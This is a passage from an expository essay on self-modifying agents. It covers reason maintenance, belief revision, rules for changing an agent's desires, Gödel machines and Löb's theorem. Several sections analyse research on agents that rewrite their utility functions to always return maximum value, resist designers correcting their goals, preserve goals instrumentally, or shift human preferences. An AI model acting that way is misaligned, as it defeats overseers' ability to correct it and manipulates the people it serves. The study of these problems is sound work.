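works :- not broken.
drive :- works.
broken :- light.
```

The solver returns one answer set, which contains *works* and *drive*. Adding the line `light.` changes the answer set to *light* and *broken*. A solver normally searches for answer sets of the whole program, whereas RMS kept one state up to date and looked for another close to it.

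### Tracing a contradiction to an assumption

RMS uses only whether each component is in or out, so it cannot detect that "the van works" and "the van is broken" conflict. If a mechanic's report gave the robot a second reason for b while the light was on, RMS would label both b and f in. Doyle complained that many accounts wrongly described the program as keeping beliefs consistent. The larger system has to specify that certain components together produce a contradiction, and a procedure called *dependency-directed backtracking* then tries to remove it.

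Suppose the robot turns the ignition and its microphone picks up no engine sound. Let q be the belief that the microphone registered silence. Let s be the belief that the microphone works, which the robot assumes unless it has the belief t, that the microphone is broken. Before turning the ignition, the robot is in {a, b, s}. The larger system has declared that b, s and q together produce a contradiction, so once q becomes a premise, the contradiction is in. The backtracker then does the following:

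1. It follows the recorded reasons back from the contradiction and finds b, s and q.
2. It keeps only the assumptions, b and s. It never removes a premise, so q is safe.
3. It sets aside any assumption that depends on another assumption. Here b and s are independent, so both remain.
4. It chooses one, say b, and adds a reason for something whose absence b requires. That component is f, and the new reason is ({s, q}, ∅, f).
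5. RMS relabels. The belief f comes in, and b, a and the contradiction go out, leaving {f, q, s}.

The new reason records the robot's conclusion that if the microphone works and picked up nothing, the van is broken. If the robot later finds that the microphone is broken, s goes out and so does f. The robot again believes that the van works, and it plans to drive.

Dependency-directed backtracking is much more selective than chronological backtracking, a common method that undoes the most recent decisions until the contradiction disappears. If the robot had just decided which parcel to load first, chronological backtracking might undo that decision even though it had nothing to do with the silence. But dependency-directed backtracking can only defeat assumptions, so a contradiction that follows from premises and ordinary inference steps alone stays in the state.

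The procedure also leaves the choice between b and s open, much as Doyle's 1980 policies did for the crane that failed to lift its load. If the backtracker had attributed the problem to the microphone, it would have added ({b, q}, ∅, t), and the robot would have ended in {a, b, q, t}, still planning to drive.

### Measuring the size of a change

An obvious way to choose is to change as little as possible. The difference between two states S and X, written S △ X, is the set of components that one has and the other lacks. Doyle compared two measures of closeness to S:

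- **Inclusion:** X is at least as close as Y if S △ X ⊆ S △ Y.
- **Counting:** X is at least as close as Y if S △ X has no more members than S △ Y.

The original backtracker embodied a complicated form of the inclusion measure. The philosopher Gilbert Harman called the counting version the Simple Measure.

For the robot, S is {a, b, s}. Blaming the van changes a, b, f and q, while blaming the microphone changes q, s and t. Neither set of changes contains the other, so the inclusion measure allows both revisions. The counting measure allows only blaming the microphone, because that takes three changes rather than four. Any change that is smallest by counting is also smallest by inclusion, but the reverse isn't always true, so counting leaves fewer ties.

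The result of counting is hard to defend here, though. The extra change comes from the plan to drive, which the robot would have to drop along with b. Counting favours keeping the belief that the van works more strongly with each plan the robot bases on that belief, although the plans are no evidence about the engine.

Both measures also ignore what a belief is about, so an agent using them would give up a law of nature as readily as a rumour. Counting the beliefs lost can even favour rumours. Suppose the robot believes that no electric van can run without charge, but two other robots have each told it of a van that ran all day on an empty battery. Giving up the law loses one belief, while giving up the stories loses two. Doyle concluded that the comparison has to consider each belief's value. People trust Newton's laws more than their neighbours' gossip because of values they have developed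 or learned. An agent could represent such values as preferences about its own beliefs.

Even the blind measures are hard to apply. Doyle knew of no efficient way to find the closest grounded state, so RMS only approximated the inclusion measure. Its updates were always grounded but sometimes changed more than necessary.

### Keeping reasons or keeping coherence

Some philosophers reject tracking the reasons for beliefs altogether. Doyle described the dispute in 1992 while defending reason maintenance. On the *foundations* view, an agent should hold a belief only while it has a good reason for it. On the *coherence* view, an agent should keep a belief as long as it fits with the others, however the agent came to hold it.

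The best-known formal theory on the coherence side, by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson (1985), takes its name, AGM, from their initials. It typically represents an agent's beliefs as a set K of sentences that contains everything that follows from it. Expansion, K + α, adds a sentence α. Contraction, K − α, removes α while losing as little as possible. To revise K by a sentence that may conflict with it, the agent first removes the sentence's negation and then adds the sentence:

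revision of K by α = (K − ¬α) + α.

Contraction usually has several possible results. If the robot believes α and β and has to stop believing "α and β", it can give up either one. AGM therefore ranks sentences by how reluctant the agent should be to give them up, an ordering called *epistemic entrenchment*.

The two approaches can give different results in the warning light example. Suppose the robot believes the van is broken only because it believes the light is on, and then learns that the light was a reflection. Under reason maintenance, it gives up both beliefs. An agent that only checks for coherence may still believe the van is broken, since nothing contradicts that belief.

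Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that the second agent is closer to how people think. In experiments, people rarely remembered their reasons for a belief, and often kept it after learning that the original evidence was worthless. Harman also considered this rational, because a person may keep a belief until they have a special reason to reject it. Gärdenfors (1990) added that recording the source of every belief takes a great deal of effort and is rarely worthwhile, because agents seldom have to withdraw a justification and most beliefs remain justified anyway.

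Doyle answered that a useful machine needn't think as people do. An agent can also follow Harman's principle within reason maintenance, by adding a reason

(∅, {"f has been challenged"}, f)

when it first adopts the belief f. The belief then survives the loss of its original evidence until something challenges it. The disagreement is therefore partly about which reasons an agent should have. An agent could reasonably add such a reason for the date of a battle it once read about, but not for a fault it inferred from a warning light.

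The argument about computational resources is harder to settle. Doyle pointed out that Gärdenfors never compared the resources needed for reasons with those needed for entrenchment, and that the usual representation of an entrenchment ordering can grow exponentially with the number of basic beliefs. AGM also doesn't specify how the ordering should change as the agent learns, and Doyle could only estimate the resources such updates would need. An agent could save these resources by keeping neither reasons nor an ordering and just making small changes, but it would then have only the blind measures to decide between a law and a rumour. Doyle and Michael Wellman proposed a compromise in 1990 that seems more promising, in which the agent records reasons but consults them only when convenient.

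Gärdenfors also argued that entrenchment makes reasons unnecessary, because the ordering already contains them. In the robot's case, K contains l and f, so it also contains "l or f" and "l or not f". These together imply l, so an agent that gives up l has to give up at least one of them. If the light was the robot's only evidence of a fault, "l or not f" should be the more entrenched. The robot then has to give up f too, because f and "l or not f" imply l. If the robot would have believed in the fault anyway, "l or f" should be the more entrenched, and the robot keeps f.

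On the definition Gärdenfors discussed, one belief is a reason for another if removing the first also removes the second. Doyle showed that this works when a belief has a single reason but has trouble when it has two. Suppose the robot sees both a warning light and a pool of oil, and either would be enough to show that the van is broken. It can lose either belief and still believe the van is broken, so the definition counts neither as a reason. The definition also allows three beliefs to be reasons for one another in a circle, which groundedness was meant to prevent.

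Doyle left open whether a better translation existed. *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* answered the question by proving that the two theories are mathematically equivalent. This equivalence removes much of the dispute over what each approach can represent, but an agent that programs itself also has to edit the representation. When the robot learns that a pool of oil means a broken van, it can add one reason, ({oil}, ∅, f). With an entrenchment ordering, it would have to work out the new rank of every sentence that fact affects.

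## Which preferences should judge a change in the agent's desires?

In 1988 Doyle asked whose preferences should decide which beliefs an agent gives up. The original backtracker followed its designer's preference for small changes, but the program did not represent that preference. Doyle thought it more natural to treat a revision as an action like any other, guided by the agent's own preferences, including preferences about what it should be like.

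This answer works well when the agent revises only its beliefs, but when it revises its desires, the preferences it uses to judge the change may also change. Doyle thought such revisions were common. For example, people read about films partly to find out whether people they identify with like a film, and so whether they should like it too.

### The predicted test and the ratified test

Doyle distinguished two ways for an agent to choose among the states it could move to next. Under the *predicted test*, it chooses the state that its present preferences rank highest. Under the *ratified test*, it chooses a state that the preferences it would have in that state rank at least as high as every alternative. Doyle took the term "ratified" from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who called a decision ratifiable if it still looks best to someone who has settled on it.

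Suppose customers complain that the robot's parcels arrive late and broken. The robot can move to state X, in which it mainly wants to deliver quickly, or to state Y, in which it mainly wants parcels to arrive intact. The preferences in each state give these scores:

| Preferences in | Score for X | Score for Y |
|---|---|---|
| the present state | 5 | 3 |
| X | 2 | 4 |
| Y | 1 | 6 |

The predicted test selects X because the robot, in its present state, scores X at 5 and Y at 3. The ratified test rejects X because a robot in X would score Y higher. Such a robot might spend its days redelivering broken parcels and wish it cared more about packing. The ratified test selects Y because a robot in Y would score Y at 6 and X at 1.

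Only scores in the same row are comparable, because each state has its own scale. Doubling every number in the last row, for example, would not change Y's preferences. So Y's score of 6 under its own preferences is not a reason to choose it over X, which scores only 5 under the present ones.

If both options stay open, a robot that repeats the predicted test also ends in Y. It moves to X, finds that its new preferences favour Y, moves there and stays. In general, the predicted test lets an agent stay in a state exactly when the preferences it has there rank that state at least as high as the alternatives, which is also what the ratified test requires. The two tests therefore give different next steps but the same possible stopping points. A robot that foresees the second move has a reason to prevent it, since its present preferences score Y only 3. It could move to X and adopt a change rule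 against leaving.

With other numbers, the ratified test may not pick out a single state. If X scores 5 and Y scores 2 by X's preferences, while Y scores 5 and X scores 2 by Y's, both states are ratified. If each state scores lower than the other by its own preferences, neither is ratified, and a robot that repeats the predicted test will switch between them forever. A designer could let the present preferences choose among several ratified states, but that does not help when no state is ratified.

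The ratified test also accepts states that nobody would want the robot to enter. Suppose that in state Z the robot wants only to sit in the depot and is content to want only that. In Z, the robot would rank Z first, so Z passes the test even if the robot's present preferences rank it last.

### Agents that can rewrite their utility functions

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved results about an agent that can replace its preferences at any moment. At each step the agent acts and selects the utility function it will have next. It then receives a percept, such as a camera image. A utility function u gives every history of actions and percepts a number from 0 to 1. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes each later step count for less, so the total value of a future is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

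Let hₜ be the history up to and including step t. An agent can value its future with the utility functions it will have later,

uₜ₊₁(hₜ) + γuₜ₊₂(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ₊₃(hₜ₊₂) + …,

or with the one it has now,

uₜ(hₜ) + γuₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + ….

It also needs to predict how it will act, which depends on its *policy*, the rule that selects an action for each history. Everitt and colleagues compared three combinations:

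| Agent | Utility function that judges later steps | Policy it expects to follow later | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the one it will have then | its present one | seeks easier goals |
| Ignorant | its present one | its present one | may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | its present one | the one it will have then | makes only harmless changes |

**The hedonistic agent.** Everitt and colleagues imagined a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it type a command instead of a move and set its utility function to always return 1. They proved that always choosing this function is optimal for a hedonistic agent, whatever it then does in the world, because every term in the sum becomes 1 and the total reaches its maximum, 1/(1 − γ). The hedonistic agent doesn't quite apply the ratified test, because it compares scores from different utility functions.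 But the constant function also passes the ratified test, because no alternative scores higher under it.

Everitt and colleagues distinguished this from *wireheading*, which *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines as manipulating the measurement of reward. The name comes from experiments in which rats stimulated electrodes in their own brains instead of looking for food. A chess program that makes the board show false wins has corrupted its evidence but hasn't changed its utility function.

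The **ignorant agent** predicts its future as if its present policy will always choose its actions. It therefore predicts the same future for two options that differ only in how they modify it, and values them equally. As a result, it may adopt a policy that ruins what it cares about.

The safety theorem for the realistic agent assumes that the agent starts with an optimal policy, knows what each modification would do, and gives every percept some chance of occurring. It also assumes that the agent's percepts and utility don't depend on the modifications themselves. Under these assumptions, every policy the agent adopts chooses actions as good, by the *original* utility function, as those of the original policy.

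The proof proceeds one step at a time. Suppose the agent considers a new policy that would act worse after some percept e, which has some chance of occurring. The agent could instead take the same action in the world and keep its original policy. This does at least as well after every percept and better after e, so adopting the new policy has a lower expected value. An optimal agent therefore doesn't adopt it, and the same argument applies at the next step. A policy that it does adopt may still act badly in situations that the agent will never reach.

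Hibbard had proved a related result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for an agent that modifies itself only if doing so strictly increases the value of its future. Everitt and colleagues removed that restriction, so their agent may also modify itself when doing so leaves that value unchanged.

The realistic agent applies the predicted test with foresight, so the theorem implies that it will keep whatever utility function it starts with, even a bad one. Everitt and colleagues noted that such an agent will resist designers who try to correct mistakes in that function. If its designers meant the function to change as the agent learned about their values, the agent will want to stop learning. The theorem also assumes that the function keeps its meaning when the rest of the agent changes.

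### Small errors that grow

No real agent optimises perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept most of this model but allowed the agent to fall short of the best achievable value by up to ε. They proved that after t steps of possible self-modification, its expected loss from then on can be as large as

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

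The reason is that the agent discounts future losses, so a loss of δ that begins at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start. Since the agent's first choice may be wrong by up to ε, the bound on δ is ε/γᵗ⁻¹, which grows exponentially with t until it reaches the largest possible loss.

For example, let γ be 0.9, so that the best possible total is 10, and let ε be 0.01. After 22 steps the possible loss is ten times ε, and by step 67 it is the full 10. Tětek and colleagues constructed an agent that comes close to this bound. The agent moves from one policy to the next, acting perfectly until it reaches a late policy under which it always takes the worst action. With these numbers, it acts well for 66 steps and achieves nothing afterwards, but at the start this plan falls short of the optimum by less than 0.01.

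Three other kinds of error don't grow in this way. An agent may optimise perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor. If its utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 at each step, it loses at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, whether at step 1 or step 1,000. The loss doesn't grow because the agent judges every successor by the same slightly wrong standard and never adopts one that is worse by that standard. If the agent also optimises imperfectly, its loss can again grow exponentially.

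These are worst cases, in which the agent has unlimited power to modify itself and no human can correct it. The comparison also assumes that an agent without this power stays within ε of the optimum in every situation, not only at the start. Still, the result undermines the hope that a nearly perfect optimiser would be nearly as safe as a perfect one. Tětek and colleagues also corrected the earlier theorem, saying it holds only with probability one. The correction makes no practical difference if every percept has some chance of occurring, as both papers assume.

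Later work found another way that judging changes by present utility can mislead an agent. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* considers an agent that makes a change only if it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility. Such a change may improve the fit to past data but expand the agent's range of possible models so much that the agent can no longer generalise reliably. The robot could score perfectly on past trips by memorising them, then fail on new streets. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the same idea to safety. An agent that can change how it learns, or which edits it accepts, may continue to perform well while corrections have less and less effect on it.

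### The case for present preferences

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro gave the best-known argument for letting an agent's present preferences judge changes to its desires. An agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self also pursues it, so it should refuse to exchange that goal for another. Omohundro expected almost all advanced systems to protect their utility functions for this reason. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to test the claim on agents with randomly selected desires, and found a bias towards keeping those desires.

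Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, accept that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, but deny that an agent is irrational if it gives the goal up. Their argument concerns means-rationality, which requires an agent to take suitable means to its ends but doesn't assess the ends. Suppose Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever somebody offers it, and she abandons that goal on Monday night. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake, and she declines. She declined cake only after she had given up the goal, so she never failed to pursue a goal she had at the time.

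A critic in an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* gave the example of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and leave the wall unfinished. The critic argued that she is irrational if she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she still wants a blue wall and is rejecting a necessary means to it. Southan and colleagues hold that means-rationality allows her to set herself up for a failure that will no longer matter to her when it occurs.

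The disagreement seems to depend on what Marian wants. She has to press the button if she wants the wall to be blue regardless of what she wants tomorrow, but not if she wants to paint only for as long as she feels like painting. People have desires of both kinds. A parent's desire for a child to be safe doesn't depend on the parent continuing to want it, while a desire for ice cream this evening usually does. Southan and colleagues are therefore right that rationality alone doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. Omohundro's argument applies to agents that judge the whole future by their present goals, which is also how Everitt and colleagues defined the realistic agent.

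Even such an agent may sometimes want to change its goals. Suppose the robot cares only about how many parcels it delivers, but customers can inspect its desires and give more parcels to robots that want to be careful. It will deliver 10 parcels if it keeps its present desire and 12 if it adopts the desire to be careful. Under the predicted test, it should then make the change. The theorem about realistic agents doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that percepts don't depend on modifications.

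Designers may want a goal that gives the agent no reason to resist or seek a change. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) aims to construct goals that lead an agent to accept updates, and includes a test for whether a goal encourages the agent to tamper with it. The test caps the value of a future with a changed goal at the value the agent would get by keeping its goal. If the cap alters which actions are best, the goal encourages tampering. For the robot, the cap lowers the value of becoming careful from 12 to 10, which removes its reason to change, so its goal fails the test.

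### Incomplete, conflicting and mistaken preferences

The predicted test works only if the agent's present preferences can rank the options, and often they can't. The robot may prefer fast delivery to slow and intact parcels to broken ones, yet have no preference between a fast delivery of broken parcels and a slow delivery of intact ones. One utility function that fits these preferences ranks X above Y, and another ranks Y above X. In 1988 Doyle called an action rational only if no alternative has a higher expected utility under any probabilities and utilities that fit the agent's attitudes. By this standard, neither move is rational. Doyle's definition of a conservative change requires only that the agent prefer no alternative to it, so it allows both moves.

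Doyle suggested that an agent in this position adopt temporary preferences so that it can act. A defender of the predicted test can accept this, but the agent then has to choose the temporary preferences, and its existing preferences may not help it choose.

Preferences about preferences can help with some of these choices and with conflicts. In Doyle's account of deliberation, the agent collects the preferences that seem relevant to a decision and checks each for exceptions. If the remaining preferences conflict, it uses preferences about preferences to discard some. The robot might have one preference for fast delivery, another for intact parcels, and a third that the second should override the first when a parcel is fragile. The third preference would settle the conflict for a box of glasses.

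The philosopher Harry Frankfurt based a theory of persons on such higher-order attitudes in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). An unwilling addict wants the drug, wants to refrain, and also wants the desire to refrain to determine what he does. If the desire for the drug is stronger, ranking desires by strength alone would endorse the addiction. Frankfurt's account explains why the addict can regard that desire as foreign to him. Doyle considered attitudes towards one's own attitudes central to rational self-government.

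Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire doesn't gain authority by being about another desire. The addict could also have a third-order desire to stop worrying about addiction. Frankfurt's answer was that the series of higher-order desires ends when a person identifies decisively with one of their desires. That answer seems to describe how people stop deliberating more than it explains why they should stop there. A designer can end the series in a machine by fixing the highest level, but then the designer's preferences determine what that level is.

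Present preferences can also be mistaken. Doyle described a child who spends a lifetime trying to satisfy a parent's desires and finds the achievements unsatisfying. The predicted test can handle many such mistakes because they concern means. If the robot wants to use the ring road only because it believes that road is fastest, a traffic report and its desire for speed are enough to correct the mistake. A mistake in a basic desire is harder to correct because the agent has no deeper preference by which to judge it. One solution is to give the agent a fixed goal of satisfying whatever values the evidence supports. It can then change its view of those values without changing its utility function, so it has no reason to stop learning. But its designer still has to specify correctly what counts as evidence.

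### Values one does not yet have

Some changes are attractive because of values the agent would acquire only by making them. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines an invitation to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say that it is wonderful and that no human could understand why. Their reports show that those who make the change approve of it afterward, but Paul argues that a human can't assign a value to the result, because nobody can know what it is like to be a vampire without becoming one. Having a first child raises the same problem. Paul suggests that people instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life and its preferences would be like.

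The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has replied that ignorance of a score is just another uncertainty. A person can consider several possible scores, use other people's reports to estimate how likely each one is, and take the average. An artificial agent might be able to reduce its ignorance further. The robot could save a copy of its state, spend a week in Y and then restore the copy with a record of the week, although by then it might refuse to be restored. Even with the record, it wouldn't know whether its verdict in Y should count for more than its verdict before the change.

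Pettigrew addressed that question in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), which proposes that a person give weight to the preferences of their past, present and future selves and combine them. In a simplified version, the robot could give its present preferences weight w and those of the state it would enter weight 1 − w. On the earlier scores, and assuming for the moment that all the scales match,

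- X is worth 5w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 3w
- Y is worth 3w + 6(1 − w) = 6 − 3w

so the robot chooses X only if w is more than 2/3. This compromise avoids an all-or-nothing choice between the two tests, but it needs a common scale, which neither of them did. If Y's preferences use numbers twice as large, Y scores itself 12, and the threshold rises to 5/6 although nothing about those preferences has changed. The designer also has to choose w, and a low value favours states that give themselves high scores for little reason.

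The same problem arises when somebody else causes the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines whether an AI system should satisfy a person's past, present or future preferences. In its example, a system's influence changes what Alice wants, and the earlier Alice would have found the outcome horrifying and the influence manipulative. Her later approval looks like weak evidence that the system served her well. The paper compares eight notions of alignment and finds that common training methods most resemble objectives that reward a system for influencing people's preferences or for locking them in. A designer who relies on the ratified test should therefore ask what caused the new preferences.

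Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) argues that neither the old self nor the new one simply makes the choice. For example, a student takes a music class to appreciate music she can't yet enjoy. She suspects that the music has a value she grasps only poorly, and she works to grasp it better, whereas a student who only wanted good marks could stop listening once the course ended. Callard calls the first student's reason *proleptic*, meaning that she acts on it before she fully understands it.

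A defender of the predicted test can answer that the student already wants to become a music lover, and that this present desire explains her choice. Callard thinks this leaves out that the student sees her own preferences as defective and expects her later self to understand better why the effort was worthwhile. Callard's account describes people well, but it is hard to turn into a rule for the robot, because somebody who is slowly talking themselves into a bad value may feel the same way. It does suggest changing desires in small steps, so that the agent can check each new preference against experience before adopting the next.

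### Where a new desire can come from

*Artificial superintelligence and its limits* argues that an agent can't produce a wholly new desire by itself. Beliefs and desires have different "directions of fit". A belief should fit the world, so a person who believes it is raining can check by looking out the window. A desire is satisfied when the world fits it, so no observation can show a person that they want rain. According to the paper, they can get that desire only from another desire, such as wanting the garden to grow, or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.

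The paper adds that desires differ in how *productive* they are, meaning how many kinds of situation they can guide behaviour in. The chess program AlphaZero wants only to reach a winning position on a digital board. It can derive a desire to move a certain pawn from this, but not a desire to make paper clips. A machine that wants to make paper clips could derive a desire to play chess if winning would get it more paper clips. The paper concludes that an agent with only unproductive desires can't become a general agent through its own reasoning.

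The argument is convincing for desires that an agent derives as means to its ends, as long as it keeps them only as means. But a means may guide behaviour in more situations than the end it served. Suppose an agent wants a particular bicycle and therefore wants money. Reason maintenance would remove the desire for money once the agent had the bicycle. If the agent instead keeps each desire until it has a reason to drop it, as Harman allowed for beliefs, the desire for money may survive and guide the agent in many new situations. AlphaZero may be too limited for this to happen, but the general claim assumes that agents always discard means they no longer need.

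In Doyle's framework, a rule can also lead from a belief to a desire. The robot might contain the reason ({customers complain about damage}, ∅, desire to handle parcels gently). When it learns of the complaints, it acquires the desire, although no earlier desire about parcels or customers was involved. One could reply that the rule came from a designer and so counts as an outside influence. If the robot wrote the rule itself, one could still ask why it did so. The explanation probably does lead back to the designer or the environment eventually, but the same is true of the robot's methods for forming beliefs.

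### Giving up every value

Doyle ended the 1988 report with the most extreme change of desires, which is to remove them all. An agent that chooses its own development has to ask "By whose values?" and can answer only with values it has inherited or adopted. It may then ask why it should have these values and not others. Doyle thought it easy to see how such an agent could reach a state in which removing all its values and beliefs was rational.

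The predicted test can lead there in small, reasonable steps. Suppose the robot dislikes frustration, and scores a satisfied desire as +1 and a frustrated one as −2. If each desire has a 60% chance of being satisfied, keeping it is worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, while dropping it is worth 0. The robot should drop them all, even though it would have satisfied most of them. Its dislike of frustration then has nothing to apply to, so it can drop that too. If every desire had a chance above two-thirds, the robot should keep them all. If the chances vary, it should drop only the desires that fall below two-thirds, which is the piecemeal revision that Doyle considered the usual route to equanimity. Doyle thought that abandoning all desires, as the Buddha advised, was sufficient to avoid suffering but perhaps not necessary for happiness.

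The robot reaches this result because it scores futures by its own satisfaction. If it scored them by how many parcels arrive, the predicted test would reject the change, since a robot without desires would deliver none. An agent whose strongest preferences are about the world is therefore much less vulnerable to the problem Doyle worries about than one that mainly wants to be content.

The ratified test offers less protection. An agent without preferences passes if the test requires only that it rank no alternative above its present state. It fails if the test requires it to rank its present state at least as high as every alternative, because it ranks nothing. Doyle treated the two versions as equivalent, but they are equivalent only when preferences are complete. An agent that has entered the empty state also has no preference that could lead it out.

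A designer can block the path with the change rule "Never drop a desire without adopting another in its place", as long as the rule also forbids its own removal.

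## How can an agent check that a rewritten skill does what it specified?

After its route planner sent the cargo bike onto a motorway, the delivery robot rewrote the planner to account for vehicle type. It now has to check whether the new planner works. This is harder than checking a revised belief, because a procedure lists steps but not their intended effects.

Suppose the old planner skipped every lane narrower than three metres. The bike planner should drop that step if the programmer added it because a van wouldn't fit, but keep it if the reason was that the map's data on narrow lanes was unreliable. The code is the same in both cases. A recorded reason for the step, like those the robot keeps for its beliefs, would show which reason applies, but few procedures come with one.

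A skill also has to work on inputs that nobody has listed. The robot can check its belief that the van works by starting the van, but a planner should return a good route between any two addresses, on any map, for any vehicle. Unlike a belief or a desire, a skill has no content that the world can match or fail to match, which is presumably why Doyle called skills "non-attitudinal" in 1988. So the agent needs a separate component that describes what the skill is for.

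### Repairing a procedure by recovering its purpose

Gerald Sussman, who later supervised Doyle's thesis, built HACKER, an early program that repaired its own procedures. He presented it in *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (1973, published as a book in 1975). HACKER moved simulated blocks with a simulated arm. It kept a library of procedures, indexed by the kind of problem each one solved. If no procedure fitted a new problem, HACKER wrote one, ran it and tried to repair it if it failed.

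For example, suppose HACKER has to stack block A on B and B on C, and writes a procedure that does so in that order. The arm can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it, so it has to undo the first step by taking A off B before it can move B. To diagnose this, HACKER needs a record that A was meant to stay on B. The procedure doesn't include one, because it contains only two instructions to move blocks. HACKER therefore builds a description of the failed run that includes the actions, their effects and what each action was for.

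HACKER then used this description to classify the bug. If a step had failed because a condition it needed didn't hold, HACKER checked whether achieving the condition at that moment would have conflicted with its other goals, and whether the condition had held earlier. If it had never held, a step was probably missing, and if it had held earlier, another step had probably undone it. HACKER had a library of patches for each type of bug. For the blocks, the patch reversed the two steps. HACKER repeated this cycle until the procedure worked or no patches were left.

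Doyle pointed out in 1980 that most of this effort went into recovering information the program had once had. HACKER "painfully sifted" its own intentions from records that its programming language kept for other purposes. The program in Doyle's thesis would store its reasons, desires, intentions and past actions as components, so that it could look them up. It would also keep a description of each procedure's intended and observed effects, and repair the procedure when the two differed. Its policies included removing a skill's undesirable side effects and extracting new skills from unexpected but useful ones.

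Doyle recast HACKER as three plans, for developing a skill, criticising it and debugging it. The debugging plan simulates a procedure before running it, because an ordinary run would leave too little information for analysing an error. Each action a has a description of the form

P → [a]Q,

which means that if P holds before a, Q holds afterwards. The simulator tries to infer P from its model of the situation. If it succeeds, it adds Q to the model of the next situation and goes on to the next action. It stops when it reaches the end or finds a problem. For the robot, the action "join the motorway" could have the condition that the vehicle may use motorways. A simulated trip by bike would then stop at that step, before any real bike reached the slip road.

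Once a procedure works, the program compiles it into a faster one for the circumstances it expects, which can reintroduce the problem. If the robot compiles its planner on the assumption that the vehicle is a van, the compiler can delete every check on the type of vehicle, since the result is always the same. The compiled planner is correct for vans, but nothing in its code shows that anyone considered other vehicles. So the robot must store the assumption with the compiled skill and recheck it when the vehicle changes.

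Doyle gave these plans only in informal English. They also depend on accurate descriptions of the individual actions. If the robot's description of "join the motorway" omits the condition about vehicles, the simulation shows the bike joining the motorway with no error.

### The Gödel machine

Simulation checks one run at a time. A proof can cover every run, and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed an agent that changes itself only on the strength of proofs. *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The machine works as follows:

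1. The designer supplies the initial software. It includes a problem solver, which may be quite ordinary, and axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software itself, what the designer knows about the environment, and a utility function.
2. While the problem solver runs, a proof searcher systematically generates pairs, each consisting of a program and a candidate proof. The program is a proposed rewrite.
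3. The searcher looks for a proof that making this rewrite now has a higher expected utility than continuing with the present software.
4. When it finds one, the machine runs the program, and the rewritten software takes over.

*2006* (2007), a later survey by Schmidhuber, notes that the rewrite may change or even delete the proof searcher. The designer chooses the utility function, and the machine uses its current version to evaluate every rewrite, including a rewrite of the function itself. The Gödel machine applies the predicted test, to use the term used for desires.

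The condition in step 3 is stricter than it looks. Write q for the rewrite and u for total future utility. The machine has to prove

E[u | switch to q now] > E[u | continue as at present].

If the machine continues as it is, it keeps searching for other rewrites. It therefore can't accept a small improvement until it has proved that waiting for a better one isn't worthwhile. Schmidhuber's theorem that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal relies on this. That optimality is relative to the axioms and the utility function, so if the axioms misdescribe the roads, the best provable rewrite may be a bad one.

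The more serious difficulty is that few useful changes have such a proof. The robot might prove from the code alone that a new planner returns exactly the same routes as the old one in half the time. But proving that a check for vehicle type will raise its expected number of deliveries would require axioms about how often it will use the bike, how traffic behaves and what customers order. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* argues that if a machine has no provably useful rewrite, humans won't find one either. That seems too strong, because programmers often find improvements by trying changes they could not have proved useful.

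### Löb's theorem

Even with good axioms, an agent that relies on proofs has trouble approving a successor that also relies on proofs, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

Let T be the agent's proof system. Write ⊢ C for "T proves C", and □C for the statement, in T's own language, that a proof of C exists in T. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) states the theorem in this notation:

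if ⊢ (□C → C), then ⊢ C.

In words, if T proves that C is true provided that T can prove C, then T proves C. A reliable system therefore cannot prove □C → C for every sentence C, even though this only expresses that its proofs are reliable. It can prove this only for sentences that it also proves outright. If C is a contradiction, □C → C means that T never proves a contradiction, so T can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

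The proof uses a sentence Ψ that refers to its own provability, so that T proves Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → C). It also uses three properties of provability, which ordinary systems of arithmetic have: if T proves X, it proves □X; if T can prove both X → Y and X, it can prove Y, and T proves this fact about itself; and T proves □X → □□X. Suppose that T proves □C → C. Then T can reason as follows:

1. If Ψ is provable, so is □Ψ → C, because the two are equivalent.
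2. If Ψ is provable, □Ψ is provable as well. Combined with step 1, this makes C provable. So □Ψ → □C.
3. By assumption, □C → C. So □Ψ → C.
4. But □Ψ → C is equivalent to Ψ, so T has now proved Ψ.
5. Since T has proved Ψ, it also proves □Ψ, and by step 3 it proves C.

### Why a proof-based agent can't simply trust a copy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to self-modification in a 2013 paper, which Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They called an agent *tiling* if it will approve building agents very similar to itself, so the design repeats like a tile.

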